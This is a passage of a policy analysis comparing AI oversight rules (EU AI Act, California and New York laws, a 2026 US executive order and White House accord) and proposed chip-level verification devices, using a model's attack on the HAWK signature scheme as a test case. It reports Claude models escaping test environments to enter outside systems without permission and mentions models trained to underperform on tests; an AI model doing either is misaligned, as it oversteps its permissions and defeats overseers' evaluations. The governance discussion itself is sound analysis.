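Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission ask a developer whether its model could help someone design a weapon, and fine the developer for refusing to answer. Privacy regulators had little basis for asking that question. California has a narrower law on the most powerful models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The American federal government relies on an executive order of June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed that September, both of which are voluntary.

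All of these rules cover cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its model had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become an American standard. That ability is close to the danger the rules cover, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company could have asked about it beforehand.

### Europe's computing threshold

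General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and the AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of those that carry "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold.

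The imaginary laboratory described earlier, which used a total of 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would have had to notify the Commission and test its model for dangerous abilities. It would have had no duties under California's law, whose threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and the change takes effect if neither objects. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing its schedules also treats silence as consent, but under the Act no single member state can block a change.

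The Commission can also add a model to the group without changing the threshold. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data and benchmark results, how independently it can act and how many businesses use it. The Commission can amend this annex by delegated act too. It can assess a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel's independent experts advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, even if the model is below 10²⁵ operations. The Commission does not have to act on an alert.

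### What the Commission may ask

The Commission can request documents and information from a developer, and must state why it wants them. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. Depending on what it finds, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer can be liable just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

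These powers depend on a catch-all definition of systemic risk. It covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely and comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. An inspector can therefore ask about a danger that isn't on any list. A developer still has some room to argue that a particular harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

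Most of the work the AI Office has described so far is cooperative. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, according to the European Commission, the Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about how they assess risks. The Commission's announcement of its new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, also describes new channels for complaints from the public, reports from developers' own staff, and complaints from businesses that build products on someone else's model. An employee who has seen a model do something unexpected can now report an ability the regulator had not thought to ask about.

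The EU AI Office may lack the staff to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Supervisors' legal authority was not enough to prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure either.

### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

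The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a developer can meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies. Most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model with systemic risk:

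- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including through automated discovery of software flaws
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also look for risks that the Code does not name. They start from the Act's broad categories, such as public health and fundamental rights, list the dangers the particular model could pose, and decide which are systemic. An appendix lists some dangers to consider, including major accidents, harm to mental health and the concentration of power. Testing must include open-ended work in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. The developer reports its findings to the AI Office when it releases the model.

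This is a large improvement on the IAEA's two annexes, whose contents date from the 1990s, because a developer has to revise its own list with each important model. But the developer also decides first whether an unfamiliar risk deserves serious study. It has some incentive to decide that the risk doesn't, because a new systemic risk brings more testing and perhaps a delayed release. The AI Office can disagree, but only if it notices the omission. The Office also plans to review the Code at least every two years, which doesn't require legislation.

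### Reviews and the omnibus

Other parts of the AI Act rely on lists. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and an annex lists "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants, that face detailed rules. The Commission must check once a year whether either list needs changing, and must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can add a high-risk use by delegated act if the use falls within an area the annex already covers, but a new ban needs ordinary legislation.

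The EU has already added a prohibition to its AI rules. In 2026, lawmakers agreed on the AI part of the digital omnibus, a Commission package that also proposed changes to the GDPR. The European Commission reports that this part bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission proposed the package. That is fast for this subject, though a legislative package was already moving through Parliament and few politicians wanted to defend the practice.

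The same law postponed most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Regulators must wait longer to use the questions lawmakers wrote for them in 2024. The delay does not cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder,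 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition has no catch-all clause. A model that helped a criminal bring down a power grid might cause far more than $1 billion of damage, but if the criminal was directing the model closely, the harm would be hard to fit under any of its three categories. Election manipulation would not count either.

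Most of the duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report with each new model and, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

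SB 53 does not give any state official the right to test a model, so the state mostly checks whether a company did what it promised. The law does protect employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions that decide which companies and models SB 53 covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of catastrophic risk is not on the list, so the department could recommend covering smaller models but has no mandate to recommend adding a new kind of catastrophe. Either change would need a new statute. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect.

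New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including in its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The most important difference from SB 53 for unforeseen risks is that the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including on what else companies should report. Officials could therefore expand the reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, though they could not change the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

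### A classified threshold in Washington

Federal policy has changed faster than any of these laws. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of very powerful models, and it listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as risks. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

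Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies and may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, though newspapers usually described the 30 days as a review before public release. The order rules out using this scheme to create any compulsory licence or approval.

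The NSA director can raise or lower the threshold without a vote or a public notice, so it is the quickest to adjust of the thresholds described here. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. If a model proved good at designing biological viruses, the order would give officials no process for classifying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if the criteria are narrow, if important developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. It also describes a wider shift in concern from how models behave to security threats such as cyberattacks.

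The government did not publish the framework it offered to companies. It met the leading developers at the White House in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that Congress could not write sound law without seeing the rest, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would favour them.

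Secrecy also makes adaptation harder. Mayhew could show that tritium was missing from the annexes to the Additional Protocol because anyone can read them, while outsiders cannot find an equivalent gap in a classified benchmark. However, developers could train a model to do badly on a published test, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help hackers. Publishing the categories of ability that the benchmark covers, but not the tasks, would meet much of the criticism at little risk.

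Outside the order, the government also gets access to models through agreements with developers. *US to assess new AI models before their release* (The Star, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that officials had renegotiated these from versions made under Biden. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

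### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
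2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people.

The word "like" leaves the list of dangers open, but nobody outside the company can require it to add one. The auditor judges only whether existing controls work as intended, and so has the same problem as the imaginary inspector of training runs. If a company has no controls for a danger it never considered, an auditor could examine everything the accord describes and report that all was well.

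Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the clause about breaking into computer systems to a series of recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies put this new danger into writing within months of discovering it, faster than any treaty in this comparison. They have agreed to keep meeting to update their standards as models improve, and they need no ratification to do so.

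The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

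The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, complained about this in November. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an auditor who agrees to a narrow scope and gives a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The example is plausible despite her commercial interest, because a company that hires its own auditor normally negotiates what the auditor will look at.

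The table compares the dangers named in each set of rules.

| Danger | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Not covered | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Not covered | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Named | Named |
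| Loss of control | Named | Named | Not covered | Partly, through checks on behaviour and unintended access |
| Manipulation | Named | Not covered | Not covered | Not named |
| Other dangers | Developers must look for them | Not covered | Not covered | Companies may add them |

### Whether anyone could have asked about HAWK

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message or software update check who sent it. NIST has been looking for new methods whose signatures a quantum computer could not forge, and HAWK, one of the candidates, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according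 to PostQuantum.com.

Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a method from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the discovery hurt no one, and it kept a weak method from becoming a standard. The same ability would be dangerous if someone used it against a signature method that protects banks or software updates.

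A regulator probably would not have learned of this risk from documents alone. The company found out that the model could break HAWK by letting it try, so if a regulator had asked for existing test results, the company might truthfully have said it had no relevant ones. A verifier would have needed access to the model, enough time, and a cryptographer who thought to ask whether it could break HAWK.

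The European rules come closest to giving a verifier all of these by right. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes automated discovery of flaws, and a weakness in a signature method fits that reasonably well. If it did not fit, the AI Office could rely on the broader definition of systemic risk. But the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, five days after Anthropic published the attack. Before then it depended on Anthropic's consent, which it may have had, since the Commission confirmed on 1 June that the two had reached an agreement on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026). The Act also requires a model to be on the European market, which Anthropic might have disputed because it had offered Mythos only to selected organisations.

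NIST was better placed to respond than anyone else in the United States. It ran the competition that HAWK had entered, and its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to receive major new models for testing. It could have asked Anthropic to let NIST cryptographers use Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the remaining candidates. That would have depended on Anthropic's co-operation and on staff in two parts of a large agency seeing the connection. The agreement also referred to access around a model's public release, and Mythos Preview had not been publicly released.

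Order 14409 concerns the right subject, and the NSA employs many of the government's codebreakers, who are among the people most likely to ask whether a model can break codes. The order allows 30 days for access, long enough to run a 60-hour attack twelve times. But Anthropic gave the model to its partners in April, months before the agencies' 1 August deadline for designing the framework. Outsiders still do not know whether the classified benchmark tests a model's ability to break codes or only its ability to break into computers.

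California's law already applied to Anthropic but would have been little help, because finding a flaw in an unused signature method is not a cyberattack and a researcher worked with the model throughout. The state could have received a summary of the catastrophic risks Anthropic saw in its internal use of models, but it had no power to ask for a particular test. New York will have similar difficulty unless its new office writes broader reporting rules. Under the White House accord, which came two months later, an auditor could raise the matter only if the company's own controls covered it or the company agreed to let the auditor look further.

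In July 2026, no regulator could have forced Anthropic to let it test the model for this ability. Those with access had it because the company had agreed. By December, the AI Office could compel such a test in Europe, but it still needs someone to suggest one. The best suggestions may come from the scientific panel or the company's own employees.

### Why governments and developers keep the scope narrow

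The Trump administration's main reason is competition. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and attributes American leadership to its absence. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump had put off signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead. He went ahead after officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" in a post quoted by CGTN (2026). The argument carries some weight where a review holds up a release. But it is not a reason for an existing review to cover only cyber abilities, since using the same 30 days to test whether a model can help with biological weapons would add no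 delay.

Developers also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company that joins the federal scheme may face more probing questions about how it built a model, what data it used and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. It adds that a government store of these details would attract attackers. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are worth far more to a thief than most of what nuclear inspectors see. The limit on inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model applies here, although the model was written about rival states.

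Meta refused to sign the European Code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. It is hard for a company to prove that it has met a duty to look for unnamed risks, and a regulator may decide in hindsight that a danger was obvious. California's shorter list gives firms much clearer notice of what the state can penalise.

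California adopted that list after a broader bill failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He objected partly because the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His objection about small models was a good one, and the yearly review of definitions may do more to answer it than the law itself did. Some developers would support a bill without the audits, however, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote.

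## AI verification rules written into hardware

Companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors, but some researchers propose giving part of the auditor's job to a device. A small processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's computations and report only whether they followed agreed rules, so a rival government could trust the report without seeing the computations. The rules would be software, so the parties could change them within months. Earlier devices that protected secrets in this way could run only the checks their builders had chosen.

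### Warhead checks that show only pass or fail

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to develop inspections for nuclear material that the two governments had released from their weapons programmes (IAEA, 2001). Ordinary measurements would have revealed details of the material that were still secret.

The Trilateral Initiative's measuring system used a computer to compare radiation readings with agreed thresholds and showed inspectors only whether a container had passed, much as the later Norwegian and British detectors did. The Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how inspectors could watch containers enter the system, check their tags and seals, and see the result.

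One test established whether plutonium was present. An American system of the same period, built to show a Russian delegation that the idea could work, also tested whether the plutonium was symmetrical. It compared neutron readings from eight banks of detectors and checked whether any bank differed from the average by 15 per cent.

Because the thresholds were built into the equipment, any new test would have required new equipment, or at least fresh approval of the old. If inspectors had wanted to test for another material, the owner would have had to confirm that the extra result revealed no secrets, and the inspectors would have had to confirm that the altered machine gave correct results. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, acknowledged that checking secret forms of material placed new demands on the IAEA's procedures and equipment. He thought the effort worthwhile because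 decades might otherwise pass before inspectors could check the material.

The three parties developed a workable method and a draft legal agreement, but political changes in Washington and Moscow ended the project in 2002. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, 13 years after the project began.

### A processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that, like the warhead filter, would hide what it inspects, but the parties could change what it checks for. The study, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, develops an idea from computer scientist David Dalrymple.

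A sealed case would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect the data and count the calculations. It would sign its statements with a secret digital key, and the case would erase the key if anyone tried to open it.

To check the size of a training run, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to the partial results it passes on, recording how much computation went into them. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. The processors add these amounts to get 9 × 10²⁵ and report only that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The verifier does not learn the exact total, the number of chips or the training method.

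The same processors could also estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach a known server and return. They could run a verifier's secret test on a laboratory's secret model and give both sides only the score. For either use, the parties would need to write and install new software but not replace the device.

The parties would also have to choose between checking and enforcement. With checking, the chip can do any computation, and its owner proves afterwards that the work was allowed. With enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks any computation that breaks its ruleset, a list of machine-readable rules.

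New software can help only where the hardware is already in place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the device into all leading chips. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) judged that engineers could design and test one such version in under two years.

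### How states would change the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic scheme for updating an enforced ruleset:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores in each guarantee processor the digital identities of the "approvers", probably major states or groups of states.
2. The processor accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it.
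3. Each ruleset expires after a set time, for example three months, and the owner must then install the current one.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on a new ruleset, a majority of them can extend the old one.
5. If nobody replaces or extends the ruleset, the chip stops working or, in some versions, falls back to a simpler set of permanent rules.

The expiry date means an owner can ignore a new rule for at most three months. Without the extension, one approver could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. A missing signature blocks a new ruleset, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, silence counts as approval.

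In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple wanted authorities to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes so they could respond to an emergency. A shorter interval would let a new rule reach every chip sooner, but it would not help governments agree on the rule or engineers write a test for a danger they had just discovered. Petrie and colleagues warn that revising the checks as AI changes may be slow and expensive, although AI programming tools could reduce the cost.

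### How often a new rule would pass

Suppose five approvers each favour a proposed rule with probability 0.8, independently of one another. The chance that all five sign is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If four signatures were enough, the chance would be 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 74 per cent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|
| Five of five | 33% |
| Four of five | 74% |
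| Three of five | 94% |

With ten approvers, the chance that all sign falls to 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme requires every approver for a new rule but only a majority to extend an old one, so with five approvers and the same odds, an extension would pass 94 per cent of the time. The old rules would usually stay in force, even if they did not cover a new danger.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because allies tend to vote together. If instead four allies each favour a rule with probability 0.95 and their rival favours it with probability 0.5, a four-of-five vote would pass the rule 90 per cent of the time, but in 41 per cent of all cases it would pass over the rival's refusal. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise write a rule that slowed only one country's chips. But a veto lets the most risk-tolerant approver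 decide how strict the rules can be.

Larger states might instead get several votes each. If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone, so that the others hold fewer than *k*. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it, because a state with three leaves the others with the seven they need to pass it.

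Different changes can require different numbers of votes. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within an agreed range. For example, a treaty could let three of five states move a computing limit anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations but require all five to add a new kind of restriction. The limit would then be easy to update, but adding a new kind of restriction to address an unforeseen danger would still require unanimous agreement.

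The number of signatures needed to extend the rules also matters. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can extend the rules without the third, or threaten to let them expire unless the third makes concessions. If one signature were enough, a state could keep its own chips on old rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

### Limits on what later rules can do

A state that accepts updatable rules is trusting the people who will write future rules. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to reassure the state, but each makes the system less adaptable.

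The fallback ruleset would guarantee that some computing was always allowed, whatever the approvers later decided. It might permit any work on a small group of chips, or the use of models that authorities had already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. But nobody could force chip owners to accept corrections to the guarantee, so a mistake in it would be permanent. For example, a model that seemed safe when authorities approved it might later prove dangerous.

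The parties could also agree that rules may only become more permissive, the reverse of FATF's ratchet. A simple way to do this is to make updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This arrangement would suit a world that had just suffered an AI disaster and wanted to ban most large computations, then allow them one at a time as evidence of safety arrived. It would fail if the parties began with loose rules and later discovered a danger, since they could not tighten them.

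Dalrymple wanted the rules to be able to permanently restrict later versions of themselves, so that governments could promise, for example, never to make a chip report on its owner. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language that could define "reporting on its owner" precisely, and a layer of software that was correct from the start and that nobody could ever change. The governments writing the rules might also be reluctant to bind themselves.

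### What the device cannot see

A guarantee processor can monitor a computation but not what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone using AI to search for flaws in a computer system. The chips perform the same work whether the person plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. When a Claude model found the attack on HAWK, a guarantee processor could have recorded how much computing the search used, but not whether the researcher would report the result or sell it. A software update would not let the processor record this, because the information is not on the chip.

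Other things may be visible on the chip but hard to define. A rule can forbid a training run above a certain size, but nobody has a precise test for whether a model is safe. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone could list every worrying ability in advance. People still have to notice a new danger before an update can add a test for it. The device can then prove that the laboratory ran the test.

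Petrie and colleagues therefore expect to need inspections, whistleblower rewards, financial records and intelligence too. These could help show who was using a model and why. They also accept that determined groups will always find some chips without the device, so it could govern only the largest AI projects. The device might be unnecessary if governments trusted one another enough to rely on simpler checks.

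### Whether the owner may refuse

Aarne and Petrie argue that a chip's owner should always know what the device is verifying and should be able to refuse, for instance if a demand is illegal. A government could still use its ordinary powers to compel the owner to answer, but it could not take the information secretly. Dalrymple similarly requires that no future update allow the device to be used for covert surveillance, and that governments publish any limits they place on a chip. Unlike a system that only verifies, however, his would let authorities block a computation even if the owner objected.

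The right to refuse means a verifier with a new question may get no answer. But the refusal would be visible, and other governments could draw conclusions from it, as the IAEA's Board did from North Korea's. States that know they can refuse may also be more willing to sign an agreement whose questions can change. The weakness of the argument is that by making verification easy, the device would also make reporting requirements somewhat easier to impose. Aarne and Petrie concede this, but reply that governments can already watch people closely if they want to.

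They also think that a system which only checks would probably last longer than one that enforces. In their model, two states have an agreement worth 1 to each. Breaking it starts a race that has a probability *P* of ending in catastrophe for both. Winning is worth *W*, and the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *D* if there is no catastrophe. Neither gains by breaking it if

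*W* × (1 − *P*) × *D* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *P* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *D* is below 0.74. If a system only checks compliance, the other state can respond as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps *D* close to one half. If that state's chips are still enforcing the old rules, it may need longer to respond, which raises *D*.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If *W* is 2, *D* must stay below 0.56. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie admit that a more realistic assumption would make cheating more tempting. They add that a system without enforcement could collapse suddenly, because every state would have unrestricted chips ready to use.

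### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), from a team led by the American research organisation RAND, compares this kind of device with other ways of checking an AI agreement. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which would aim to confirm that declared work was lawful and that nobody was hiding undeclared work. The table adds what each layer would need to answer a question nobody had foreseen.

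| Layer | How it works | What a new question would need |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | New software, and records that contain the relevant facts |
| Network taps | Separate devices examine data passing between chips | New analysis of the data |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure signs of computing such as power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of declared work | A new test on the repeated work, since the meters show only roughly how much computing took place |
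| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | An employee who notices the problem and has permission to report it |
| Interviews | Verifiers question employees | Agreement on what the interviewer may ask |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence by their own means | A government's decision to look |

Baker and colleagues considered only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so their layers would not necessarily catch a small follow-up run like the imaginary laboratory's. The three technical layers also depend on who designs the tests. A fixed test requires its designers to foresee what will matter. A human auditor can invent a new test after seeing an odd result, but learns more of the laboratory's secrets in the process. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor might eventually do the same job and have its memory wiped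 afterwards, though they were unsure when one would be reliable enough.

By mid-2025 the technical layers were still at an early stage. The UK AI Security Institute had run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation, that used existing chip security features to test AI models confidentially. Baker and colleagues did not expect those features to withstand a determined government. They counted $4.1 million in grants for flexible guarantees in 2024, and a funder had announced $2 million to $10 million more in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a major programme would cost $10 million to $100 million.

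### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need far less new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including how a laboratory developed a model and how a factory made its chips. They can also reveal dangers that nobody thought to measure, as can the EU's new channel for reports from developers' staff.

Projects become harder to hide as more people work on them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 named 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini named 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that a laboratory regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier, each for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported a problem. This would work less well if AI took over more of the engineering and fewer people knew what a laboratory was doing.

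To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit whistleblowers and interviewers to a narrow set of agreed subjects. The two sides could settle in advance what a verifier may ask, and employees could tell their employer if the verifier went further. These limits make a programme easier to accept, but they again restrict it to subjects listed in advance. A programme that protects only reports of violations might not protect an engineer who reports that a model has learned to do something dangerous that the agreement does not forbid.

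A small addition to the agreement could help by letting staff report any serious danger they had seen, in a few sentences and without handing over code or data. The narrow limits on what the verifier may ask in return would stay in place. The verifier could not demand these reports, but after receiving one it could ask the parties to add a question.

### Putting new questions to old records

Stored records let a verifier ask new questions about past work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that whenever engineers improve the software that recognises forbidden work, they could run it again over older logs. A laboratory that had escaped notice would risk being caught after each later improvement. If an unforeseen danger emerged, the logs could show whether the risky method had already been used.

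Cost would not be the main obstacle to logging each chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a log would take up 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or about 78 gigabytes in 90 days. Storing that would cost about $3.50 per chip at the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes. The log would describe the kind of computing a chip did, but not what a user asked a model or what the model replied.

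Verifying work by repeating part of it requires more sensitive records, including training data or users' requests, which might contain medical files or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping these records briefly, perhaps only for days, or letting the data's owners store them. Small users could be exempt, and a verifier might need only a random sample. Each option reduces the harm from a leak but leaves fewer records for investigating questions that arise later. European purpose limitation rules would also favour early deletion.

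Laboratories could keep logs of operations for months but delete users' requests after a few days. If a danger were discovered in December, a verifier could then check whether anyone had trained a model in the risky way since September, but not what people had asked that model to do. Petrie and Aarne also suggest leaving the logs with the laboratory and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the methods they reveal are no longer new.

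## Ways of amending an AI regime, compared

Software updates could put a new rule on every AI chip with a guarantee processor within three months, but only once governments had agreed on the rule. The other seven regimes give some idea of how long agreement takes, because each faced a danger that its rules did not cover. The table shows one such episode from each.

| Regime | Trigger | Who decided | Could a party opt out? | Trigger to rule | Rule to wide coverage |
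|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Secret plants found in Iraq, 1991 | IAEA Board, then each state | Yes, by not signing | 6 years | 28 years to reach 144 states |
| Chemical weapons | Salisbury poisoning, March 2018 | All members, by consensus | No | 21 months | 6 months, for all members |
| Missile treaties | Russia's new weapons, March 2018 | The United States and Russia | Yes, either could refuse | No rule in almost 8 years | None |
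| Bank stress tests | Failure of SVB, March 2023 | Federal Reserve | No | About a year | At once, but with no effect on capital requirements |
| Money-laundering standards | Attacks of September 2001 | FATF's members | Yes, at the risk of public listing | 49 days | More than 14 years |
| Privacy law | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Italian regulator | Only by leaving Italy | 4 months | 21 months to a common EU opinion |
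| AI safety pledges | AI models entering outside systems, reported in 2026 | White House and six companies | Yes | Some months | Six companies so far |
| Updatable chips (proposed) | None yet | Every approving state | In some versions, by refusing to answer | Unknown | 3 months, after 4 to 8 years to equip the chips |

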